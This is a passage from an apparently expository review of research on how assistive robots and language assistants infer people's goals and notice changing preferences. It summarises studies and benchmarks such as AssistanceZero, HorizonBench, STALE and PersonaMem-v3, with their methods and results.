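
### When people act so as to be understood

The cook may also choose an action partly to show the robot what the goal is, as people have reason to do in an assistance game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) calls this behaviour pedagogic. A pragmatic robot assumes that people do this, while a literal robot assumes that they act only to complete the task.

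Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a puzzle about building blocks to show how much difference this can make. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape, the side shape, needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, the mixed shape, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person wants the side shape and puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the side shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the mixed shape would do it half the time. If b was its earlier belief in the side shape, its new belief is

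2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person couldn't have prevented this, because putting their own block on top would have been wrong too. Whenever b is below one third, no action by the person can make this robot build the side shape.

A pragmatic robot also considers the move the person didn't make. Someone who wanted the mixed shape could have made that clear by putting their block on top, which would have ruled out the side shape. Since they put it at the side instead, the robot infers that they want the side shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot can be certain after one move, whatever it believed before.

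This could be especially useful after a goal change, when the robot's belief in the new goal is usually low. Suppose its belief that the cook has switched from a smoothie to a parfait is 0.06, and the cook then does something they would always do for a parfait but only half the time for a smoothie. A literal robot's belief in the parfait rises to 0.11. It would need four such actions in total to favour the parfait, whereas a pragmatic robot might need only one.

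Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough if every goal has its own signal and sending it takes the person no extra effort. The puzzle meets the effort condition because the mixed shape is equally easy to build in either order. Their results come from calculations about idealised partners, without human participants, and assume that the goal stays fixed.

Real people may not signal so neatly. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a literal robot paired with someone who is trying to teach it always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with someone who isn't. Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is therefore at least as bad as failing to recognise that they are. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for a person who isn't teaching, so a pragmatic one can't do better with that person. If the person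 then starts teaching the literal robot, the result can only stay the same or improve.

Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid in which some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. Some played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch. The literal robot inferred which colours were safe at least as well as the pragmatic one, even from people who were trying to teach. One reason may be that the literal model better described about 30 percent of those who had been asked to teach. In simulations, this mix of people lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 percent and hardly affected the literal robot's, but it didn't explain the whole gap.

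Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to people's actions even if its model of them is inaccurate, so people have more control over what it does. This helps if the cook is trying to get through to a robot that is stuck on the old goal. But if the cook poured yogurt into the glass only to measure it, the same responsiveness makes the robot abandon a smoothie the cook still wants. When the robot can't tell whether the cook meant the pour as a signal, it can again find out with little wasted effort by fetching something that both dishes need.

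## Tests of goal inference in shared tasks

Inferring a goal is useful only if the person then finishes sooner or with less effort. Tests of these assistants can therefore check separately whether the assistant can infer the goal, whether the inference improves what the pair achieve together, and whether it still does so when the goal changes without notice. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next. For example, a robot that recognises the cook's parfait only once it is finished has inferred the goal correctly but too late to help.

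Many earlier results concern only how well a system infers goals. CLIPS usually favoured the right gem in a maze, and Contreras and colleagues measured how soon GUIDER 2.0 settled on a target in recordings of people it wasn't helping. To find out whether inferring goals helps a person and an assistant do better together, researchers need to compare assistants that infer goals with similar ones that don't.

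### Replanning while the person is still moving

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested goal inference with 196 people online. Each person worked with a virtual robot to clear five or six tasks from a screen as fast as possible. The person controlled a cartoon figure on a scooter, which travelled to the task they clicked on. Some tasks needed only one partner and others needed both at once, but the person and the robot couldn't communicate.

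Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot divided up the tasks at the start and changed this plan only if the plan became unworkable. The reactive robot made a new plan whenever the person reached a task. The predictive robot made new plans while the person was still on the way to a task.

For half the participants, the software told the predictive robot which task the person had clicked on. For the other half, the robot inferred the task from the figure's path, assuming noisily rational choice. The figure travelled in a curve because a straight line would have revealed its target almost immediately. The robot's best guess was wrong 27 percent of the time.

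| Comparison | Time saved per round | Gain in ratings (seven-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive robot over fixed robot | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive robot that inferred the task, over reactive robot | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive robot that knew the task, over reactive robot | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

Despite its many wrong guesses, the robot that inferred the task saved about two thirds as much time as the one that knew it. Some of the benefit probably came from less duplicated effort. The reactive robot competed with the person for the same one-person task 14.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for the robot that inferred the task and 1.5 percent for the one that knew it.

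Wrong guesses also did little harm in this game, because all the tasks needed doing anyway. The robot that inferred the task completed slightly more one-person tasks than the one that knew it, and Liu and colleagues suspect this was because wrong guesses led it to do other tasks on the list. By contrast, a kitchen robot that guesses wrong may spoil a smoothie by adding oats.

Because the figure couldn't turn back once the person had clicked, the person's target changed only after they had completed a task. The robot could see when that happened, so the study didn't test unannounced changes. Liu and colleagues planned a follow-up in which people would steer the figure themselves.

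Later studies used real robots. In the gaze-and-movement test by Genua and colleagues, inference cut the operators' control input by at least 60 percent and the length of the arm's path by at least 44 percent, compared with the two distance-based methods. But the study had no unassisted condition, and the operators picked up the items in a set order, so the target changed only between items.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), twelve people shared control of a robot arm with a system that had no predefined list of tasks and had to work out what they might be trying to do. The system inferred their goals more accurately than CASPER, an earlier system that uses vision-language models, and spent more time helping relative to its inference time.

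### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

A robot can keep a separate probability for each of six tasks on a screen. Laidlaw and colleagues created the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person builds a house from blocks, following a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the blocks and the person's actions but not the blueprint. The pair gains one point for each block placed or removed correctly and loses one for each block placed or removed incorrectly.

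No assistant could go through that many houses one by one, so AssistanceZero predicts the house position by position. Its neural network reads the history of the game and estimates which of ten block types (including air) belongs in each of 1,100 positions. The network also predicts the person's next action. A planner then uses both predictions in a tree search, a method that tries out possible futures, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess and Go:

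1. Choose a promising action for the assistant.
2. Draw a likely action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. Estimate the reward for both actions, averaged over the block types the network thinks possible.
4. Continue from the new position, estimate the value of whatever lies beyond the search, and use the total to update how promising the first action looks.

Suppose the network gives a 70 percent chance that an empty position should hold a brick. Placing one there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance is only 40 percent, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant should work elsewhere until the person's actions make the design clearer.

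Separating prediction from planning made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had to learn both skills from the reward alone. Most of its early block placements were wrong, so it learned to do very little. Its best version built 7 percent of the house, compared with 27 percent for AssistanceZero with the same simulated partner. When the researchers removed the AssistanceZero network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero, so it depended on what it had learned from the person's past actions.

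AssistanceZero is trained with a simulated person, and its performance depends on which simulation is used. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two simulations that were trained only to maximise reward, one of which approximated noisily rational choice. In five minutes, both finished at least 96 percent of the house, while real people finished 42 percent. These simulations predicted people's actions badly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The researchers settled on a simulation that built at close to human speed and combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions.

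They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint and acted only when it was confident, much like a code autocomplete tool. The second began as a copy of the first and then learned to imitate a human expert who had helped people build. This second step corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, an early stage in training language assistants.

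| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's building actions | Assistant's share of the house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 27 percent of their actions, while the imitators saved about 2 percent. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the second imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could train in simulation. The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it didn't test the latter. Testing it would have required annotators to compare single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

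Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order and without knowing which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human.

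The assistant's ability to learn from corrections impressed participants. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The assistant inferred the goal from an implicit cue, but the goal hadn't changed, because the game selects a blueprint at the start and keeps it until the end. The assistant had guessed the wrong height. A person who decided halfway through that they wanted lower walls might break the same block, and the assistant might respond just as well. But it had trained only on fixed blueprints, so its training did not require it to learn that older actions can stop being evidence about the current goal.

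### Helping before the goal is certain

AssistanceZero learns from practice when to help, whereas *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses an explicit rule. A simulated actor has to reach one of several rooms behind coloured doors that need matching keys. A helper can pass through walls, fetch keys and open doors, but it doesn't know which room is the actor's goal.

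The helper doesn't wait until it is confident. At every step, it scores each job it could do:

expected benefit of a job = sum over goals of belief in the goal × steps the job would save the actor

The helper then takes one step towards the job with the highest expected benefit and recalculates. Suppose opening the blue door would save 6 steps if the actor wants the red room, and opening the red door would save 5 if the actor wants the green one (invented figures). At even odds, the expected benefits are 3 and 2.5 steps, so the helper heads for the blue door. If the helper's estimate of the probability that the actor wants the green room rises to 0.8, the expected benefits become 1.2 and 4, and it turns towards the red door. The rule does not account for the helper's own effort or any benefit from waiting to learn more.

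Shen and colleagues tested the rule on 500 layouts with two to six possible goals. The actor needed 54.6 steps on average without help.

| Helper | Average steps saved |
| --- | --- |
| Opens the nearest door with the nearest key | 4.1 |
| Uses the benefit formula but always treats all goals as equally likely | 10.1 |
| Commits to the likeliest goal after six actions | 9.9 |
| Commits once its belief in a goal is 0.05 above even odds | 12.0 |
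| Updates its belief and never commits | 13.7 |

The helper in the second row saved 10.1 steps without inferring the goal, by choosing doors that would help on average. Inferring the goal saved another 3.6 steps, about a quarter of the total saving. A helper that committed to one goal after six actions lost this extra saving because it could not revise a wrong guess. Even the best helper saved no steps in about 35 percent of the layouts.

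Inferring the goal helped less when the actor behaved erratically. Shen and colleagues made the actor take random actions with a probability of up to 0.5. When the probability was 0.2, the helper that updated its belief saved 24.7 steps, compared with 23.5 for one that treated all goals as equally likely. At 0.4, the method that committed to a goal above a threshold did slightly better than their proposed method, although they describe theirs as best at every noise level.

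The actor was a script that had a fixed goal and followed the best plan except when it took random actions. Because the helper never commits to one guess about the goal, it should recover from a goal change more easily than a helper that commits permanently. But it doesn't model the probability that the actor will switch goals, so it could still be slow to detect a change.

### What theory guarantees over many rounds

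Experiments test only particular assistants, so they don't show how well an assistant could do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on this for a simple game with many rounds. In each round, the person learns their goal for that round and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds with one action. Both then receive the same reward. The assistant sees this reward but not what its other actions would have earned.

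A cook might take out a container, such as a glass, each morning, and a robot then fetches one ingredient. At first the robot doesn't know what the glass means and the cook doesn't know what the robot will do when it sees one, so they need to develop a code.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward with that of the best code in hindsight. A code is a fixed pair of rules. One rule gives the person's action for each goal, and the other gives the assistant's response to each action. Regret measures how far the pair fall short of a set share of that benchmark:

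regret = (1 − 1/e) × reward from the best code − reward the pair earned

The number e is about 2.718, so 1 − 1/e is about 0.632. If the best code would have earned 1,000 points over all the rounds, the pair have no regret once they earn 632.

The paper gives learning algorithms for both players whose regret after T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a way to encode new rules as sequences of actions, regret grows only like the square root of T, and the same improvement takes 100 times as many rounds.

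The 63 percent comes from the difficulty of finding the best code. With 30 goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10⁴⁰ possible codes. The algorithm avoids searching them all by using diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Pairing another action with a response adds less if the code already serves the same goals well.

The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which it can choose fractions of pairings, then picks whole pairings at random in proportion to those fractions. Suppose any of ten pairings would serve the parfait, and each has a one in ten chance of being picked. The chance that none is picked is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. With more pairings and smaller chances, this figure rises towards 1/e, or 37 percent, so the algorithm keeps at least 63 percent of the value.

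Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think this is false. The limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant could still do better with a particular cook.

The theory allows the person's goal to change every round, but the whole sequence of goals must be fixed before the game starts. The paper proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist if goals can depend on earlier rounds. Each player also takes only one action per round, so the theory doesn't cover a person who changes goals partway through a multi-step task, such as cooking a recipe. The person must also follow a prescribed algorithm that works out a new code from all their past goals, which is a lot to ask of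 someone doing an everyday task.

### When the goal changes without notice

There is much less evidence from real people about goal changes during a task. The changing-recipes study by Ghose and colleagues used simulated cooks and one of the researchers, and the partners in the UA-ToM tests were scripted robot arms. But Jain and Argall had participants change targets midway and found that allowing for switches improved inference.

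In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had twelve people steer a robot arm to pick up one of three pieces of stationery, using a game controller in some trials and a device with physical feedback in others. In some trials, they kept the same target throughout. In others, they changed targets without the robot being warned. A sound cued them to change when the arm crossed an invisible line, and in the hardest trials they switched to another object and then back again.

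The participants used three forms of control:

- **No assistance:** the arm followed the person's commands.
- **Standard assistance:** the robot inferred the target and shared the steering, as in Jain and Argall's study.
- **Assistance with feedback:** the robot also changed how the arm responded to movement. When its confidence was low, the arm resisted movements away from the inferred target more than movements towards it. When its confidence was high, the arm guided the person towards that target.

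Overall, standard assistance shortened the task compared with no assistance, and adding feedback shortened it further. But standard assistance didn't reduce disagreement, which measures how far the person's and the robot's commands point in different directions. When people switched back and forth, disagreement was higher with standard assistance than with no assistance. Assistance with feedback reduced disagreement significantly, especially in the trials with goal changes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred assistance with feedback.

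This suggests that an assistant can save time overall and still work against a person who has changed their mind. The inference may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues included a fast signal, based on the direction of the latest command, to help the robot respond to new goals. But their formula for updating the robot's belief about the goal does not include a probability that the person will switch goals, so the robot could still be slow to follow a change.

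The feedback left that formula unchanged, but it let people feel which object the robot had inferred they wanted, so they could correct the robot sooner. It also pushed them towards that object, and they reported adjusting their movements in response to the robot's cues. Lower disagreement could therefore mean that the robot inferred their goals more accurately, or that they were more willing to go where it was already heading.

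## Language assistants and changes the user never states

A language assistant may get only a few relevant remarks in a month, whereas a robot that helps someone steer an arm gets new evidence about their target several times a second. The most important remark may not mention the user's wishes. Suppose a user likes to discuss big questions in a Socratic style, in which the assistant mostly replies with further questions. Later she mentions that she has become a chief executive. She now prefers direct frameworks she can apply, but she never says so. An assistant that remembers her new job may still fail to infer this preference, and reply with more questions when she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked.

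Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) use this example in *HorizonBench*, a test of whether language models notice such changes. The news of the promotion is an implicit cue about a lasting preference for how the assistant should answer, not about the goal of one task. But like the kitchen robot, the assistant has to decide how much the earlier evidence still counts.

### Writing a history around a known change

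Real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed, so nobody can mark an assistant's guess right or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore work backwards. They first decide what a simulated user wants at each point, then have a language model write the conversations:

1. Each user starts with a set of linked preferences. For example, diet affects the choice of restaurant, which affects plans with friends.
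2. Each life event has a 15 percent chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, a language model invents the event along with clearly different new values for two to five linked preferences.
3. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new values.
4. Later conversations follow the new preferences and sometimes reveal them.
5. The test question offers five replies and asks which one suits the user now. Each reply reflects a different value of the same preference. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies reflects the old value.

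The 15 percent comes from a 13-week study in which 160 people completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings on a seven-point scale. In each survey, they described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again. For 17.5 percent of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points.

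That figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 69.6 percent if a one-point change counted and 6.6 percent if only four-point changes did. The calculation doesn't subtract the ordinary variation between two ratings of the same thing. The sample was narrow, since 87 percent of participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

Even so, the survey gives a rough idea of how likely an event is to change a preference. Leaving out events that moved only one of the six ratings or all six, an average of 2.6 ratings moved in the events that counted, so any given preference changed in about 8 percent of all events. An assistant that assumed a new preference after every piece of news would therefore usually be wrong. To raise the probability of a change from 8 to 50 percent, a later remark would have to be about 12 times as likely under the new preference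 as under the old one.

### How 25 models did

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of history averaging 163,000 tokens. The user's preference has changed in 59 percent of the questions. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing.

Those very low scores partly result from how Li and colleagues chose the questions. Five models first tried 45,006 candidates without seeing the history, and the researchers kept only the questions that all five got wrong. This removes questions that anyone could answer from the options alone, but it also favours questions in which the most natural-looking reply is wrong, so a model that chooses replies by their general appeal will do worse than chance. When the researchers instead kept questions that at least three of the five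 models got wrong, the average score rose by 11.9 points. The 52.8 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 percent of the time, more than the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

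This second effect also depends heavily on which of three language models wrote the simulated user's history. In questions from OpenAI's o3, the outdated reply accounted for 38.2 percent of the errors. In those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which together make up 77 percent of the benchmark, it accounted for 25.7 and 24.6 percent, about the share it would have if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

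The effect was larger in a separate set of questions about preferences that had come up in the previous two weeks. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences grew to 5.7 points, and the outdated reply accounted for 47.7 percent of the errors. So the length of the history can't be the whole explanation.

### Forgetting and failing to update

An assistant may give an outdated answer because it failed to find the relevant conversation among thousands of others, or because it found the conversation but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Li and colleagues separated these cases by testing two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions.

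The first test kept only the conversations that showed the old preference, the conversation about the life event, and any later conversations that showed the new preference. This cut the typical history to about 5,300 tokens. If forgetting were the problem, scores should have gone up. The second test added one sentence in which the user says that the preference has changed and what it is now.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
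| --- | --- | --- |
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

The added sentence raised the two models' scores by 22 and 11 points, while removing the irrelevant material didn't help either one. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised scores nearly as much, so the models weren't just matching words. These results are good evidence that both models often fail to infer a change from an event they have just read about.

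The assistants also had difficulty when they were told what the user wanted. A sentence stating it removed about 30 percent of Astra's errors and 26 percent of Argon's. Astra still got half the questions wrong, perhaps because the filter had selected questions in which another reply looked more natural.

Some questions may also have no clear answer. When three people read the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions, and all three did for 42. On those 42, Argon scored 76.2 percent with the full history and Astra 33.3 percent. People can therefore usually infer the new preference, but a language model invented these events to cause the change, whereas a real promotion has no intended effect on how someone likes to receive advice.

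The two newer models answered only these 200 questions. Li and colleagues haven't tested GPT-6.2 Astra or any Claude model newer than Opus 4.5, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

Searching the history for relevant passages, as many assistants do, lowered scores. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1 to 42.2 percent when it read only the ten turns that best matched the question's keywords. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, while a random draw would have found it for 22.1 percent. A question about being respected or liked, for example, shares few words with the news of a promotion.

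Weaker models sometimes return to a user's old preference even after the user has stated a change. In a test from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user changes their preferred learning style from visual to reading, and a later message mentions the visual style as a past choice. The small model Qwen2.5-7B gave the old answer 14.8 percent of the time, rising to 36.7 percent when such a reminder was moved closer to the final question. GPT-4o never gave it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a more basic version of the skill, in which a speaker implies something and then takes it back. For example, "Some of the guests have arrived" suggests that others haven't, until the speaker adds that everyone is there. Models were worse than people at recognising what a speaker had implied and at revising that inference.

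### Facts that stop being true

A user's circumstances can also change what an assistant should do, even if the user's tastes stay the same. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they mention that they broke a leg playing basketball. They say nothing about cycling, but an assistant planning their commute for the following week should not include it.

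The benchmark has 400 such cases within histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one. For example, someone who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the new remark affects the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg affects the commute. Chao and colleagues ask about each case in three ways:

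- **A direct question:** does the user still commute by bike?
- **A false premise:** since the user rides every day, can the assistant draw up a maintenance plan?
- **An ordinary request:** can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for changes to the same fact and the second is for indirect changes.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Average |
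| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without added memory, usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but seldom flagged the problem when a request assumed the old fact was still true. Users often phrase requests this way because they don't check their assumptions before asking for help.

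A memory system can retrieve evidence that a fact has changed and still fail to use it. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the direct and false-premise questions. When it retrieved that evidence for a false-premise question, it still failed 99 percent of the time. It had stored the old and new facts side by side and almost never marked the old one for revision.

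When new information arrives, CUPMEM, the researchers' own fix, has a language model compare it with the stored facts and decide whether to keep each one, mark it as outdated, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. The model also checks related areas, so news about the user's leg leads it to check facts about their travel habits. When the user later asks for something, the assistant relies only on facts still marked as current and treats outdated ones as history.

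This repair raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, mostly through the direct and false-premise questions. It was least effective on ordinary requests, which are the closest to everyday use and so where users would need it most. On those, GPT-4o-mini reached only 32 and 43 percent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system.

The cases also treat one remark as enough evidence of a change. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat, and the answer counted as correct is that they no longer live there, though they could be on holiday. A broken leg also heals, so an assistant that permanently deleted the user's cycling habit from its memory would be wrong again a few months later. CUPMEM at least keeps outdated facts on record.

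### When the evidence is mixed

An assistant that isn't sure whether a preference still holds has options besides following it or dropping it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says she prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and finally says she has come to enjoy something sweet. Her preference for savoury food is first established, then uncertain, then revised. At each stage the assistant could act on the preference, ask an open question, check whether the preference still holds, offer a mix of options, or openly change course.

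In one study, people saw 500 dialogues in five languages and chose the reply they liked best. When the user's preference was established, 90.4 percent of choices went to replies that simply acted on it. When it was uncertain, people divided their choices almost evenly between replies that asked, checked or offered a mix. Even after the user had contradicted the old preference, only 26.2 percent of choices went to replies that changed course outright, and about two thirds went to the more tentative approaches. People seem to want an assistant to notice a change without being too sure of it.

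Dey and colleagues then tested eight models by having them choose among four ready-made replies, two of which took an approach that people found acceptable. In a second test, the models wrote their own replies.

| State of the preference | People's choices that acted on it | Models' own replies that mainly acted on it | Acceptable approach when choosing | Acceptable approach when writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
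| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 83.5% | 47.9% |

More than half the time, the models kept acting on a preference that the user had already contradicted. The two right-hand columns aren't directly comparable, because guessing among the ready-made replies would score 50 percent. But when the researchers told the models which approach to take, the models carried it out on 95 percent of turns, which also supports the conclusion that they could recognise and follow a suitable approach but often didn't select one unprompted. Similarly, in *STALE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised outdated facts when asked, but then went along with requests that assumed those facts were still true.

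Better prompts made little difference. Worked examples raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 points for revised preferences and lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. The examples made the models more cautious in general but no better at identifying when caution was needed.

Training worked better. From the internal activations of four small open models, the researchers could read off the state of the preference with 80.5 percent accuracy (33.3 percent by chance) and the approach the model was about to take with 70 percent (20 percent by chance). But the two signals were almost unrelated, as though the models registered that a preference was in doubt and then ignored it. So the researchers added a reward that was higher when the approach decoded from the activations matched what people preferred in that state:

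reward = −KL(decoded probabilities of each approach, people's preferences in this state)

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average share of acceptable replies from 48.0 to 55.5 percent, and with the extra reward the share reached 65.5 percent. Language models wrote both the training conversations and the test, so the gain with real users could be smaller.

### Inferring too much from three facts

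Pushing assistants to infer more has a drawback, because they already make up a lot about their users. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person, such as that they are a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and have a cat that knocked over their coffee. The models then did six tasks for that person, including choosing a birthday gift and describing their home.

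Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged 143,616 of the resulting claims about users. It classed between 35 and 49 percent of each model's claims as stereotypes or inventions. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with one human annotator 95 percent of the time about whether the facts supported the claim.

The rate was 27.0 percent for the gift task, where rock climbing is a useful hint, and 57.8 percent for the home task, where the three facts reveal almost nothing. Describing a stranger's apartment from those facts requires making things up, so part of the overall rate reflects what Sun and colleagues asked for. When they asked models to list what they could infer from the facts, only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences were wrong. Here too, models were more careful when asked about the evidence than when carrying out a task.

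Unsupported guesses do more harm if the assistant stores them. In a pilot with two simulated users, GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. One entry, "urban professional lifestyle", remained after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. But the models had been instructed to keep earlier entries, which makes the growth less surprising.

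The same assistant can easily miss a user's promotion and invent an apartment the user doesn't have. If it stores a guess as though the user had stated it, later evidence has to overturn what looks like an established preference. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated, inferred from particular evidence, or generated without evidence. An assistant could then drop a weak guess after one contrary remark, but ask before dropping something the user had said outright.

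### Preferences that fade, narrow or expire

In *HorizonBench*, a preference changes all at once from one value to another. Records of what people do online suggest that preferences change in more varied ways. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than a million social media events covering 30 days for 200 users. It describes preferences that strengthen, fade, become more specific or reverse, and short-term intents that expire when a trip, a purchase or a medical appointment is over. A trip has an end date, so an assistant could expect a trip-related intent to end even if the user does nothing to show it.

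Nearly 64 percent of the events were skips, in which the user scrolled past something. Skips are weak evidence of dislike, because the user may just have been busy or distracted. Jiang and colleagues therefore ignored single skips and counted only strong, repeated patterns. For other events, they gave one point to each explicit action that supported a preference, such as a like, and half a point to each implicit one, such as lingering on a post. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit. A short-term intent needed only 3, because it would be over before 50 points could build up. The lower threshold detects intents sooner but produces more false alarms.

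The users are more artificial than the events because the underlying dataset, to protect privacy, pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user from the pool. When one of a user's interests seems to fade and another replaces it, the two could therefore belong to different people. GPT-5.5 then added biographies, messages and conversations.

On questions about preferences that had changed or expired, eight combinations of model and method scored between 56.9 and 79.7 percent. GPT-5.5 scored highest when it worked from written notes that it updated over time, compared with 73.1 percent when it read the full history. When a user had moved to another city without saying so and wanted a local recommendation, seven of the eight combinations scored between 46.7 and 53.3 percent, and the eighth, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 70.0 percent.

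Notes helped here but made models worse on *HorizonBench*. One possible reason is that summaries preserve repeated behaviour but easily lose the meaning of a single event if the model doesn't identify the event as significant when it writes the note.

### Edits, undone changes and screen activity

People who write code or documents with an assistant leave much denser evidence of their goals than people who only chat. In *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,246 developers for three days as they worked on their own projects, collecting about 4.6 million events. They test whether a model can infer what a developer is trying to do from a stretch of this activity. In one example, a developer writes a function that retries failed requests, then opens several files that make requests. The correct inference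 is that they want to use the new function in those files.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on its first attempt 13.57 percent of the time, the best result for a model that saw only the developer's activity. GPT-5.4 scored 6.59 percent from the activity alone and 35.57 percent when it could also explore the project's code. Knowing what the code was for made the same activity much easier to interpret. But the agents that explored the code made an average of 23 tool calls per prediction, so the developer may have moved on to something else by the time they finish.

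Edits were by far the most useful cue. Claude's score fell to 4.22 percent without them, compared with 11.86 percent without terminal commands and 12.78 percent without cursor movements. A language model and two expert reviewers supplied the correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with them rather than with the developers.

Undone changes are harder to interpret. One developer, fixing a crash in a login function, added a check for a missing value, undid it, and added a different check with a fallback. They had changed their plan but not their goal, so an assistant that took the undo for a goal change would have been wrong. The developer also opened two unrelated files. Simulated developers rarely did anything like this and mostly went straight to the solution. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on simulated activity alone lowered its score from 2.53 to 1.97 percent. Training it on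 real activity raised the score to 5.84 percent, and training it on simulated and then real activity raised it to 7.63 percent.

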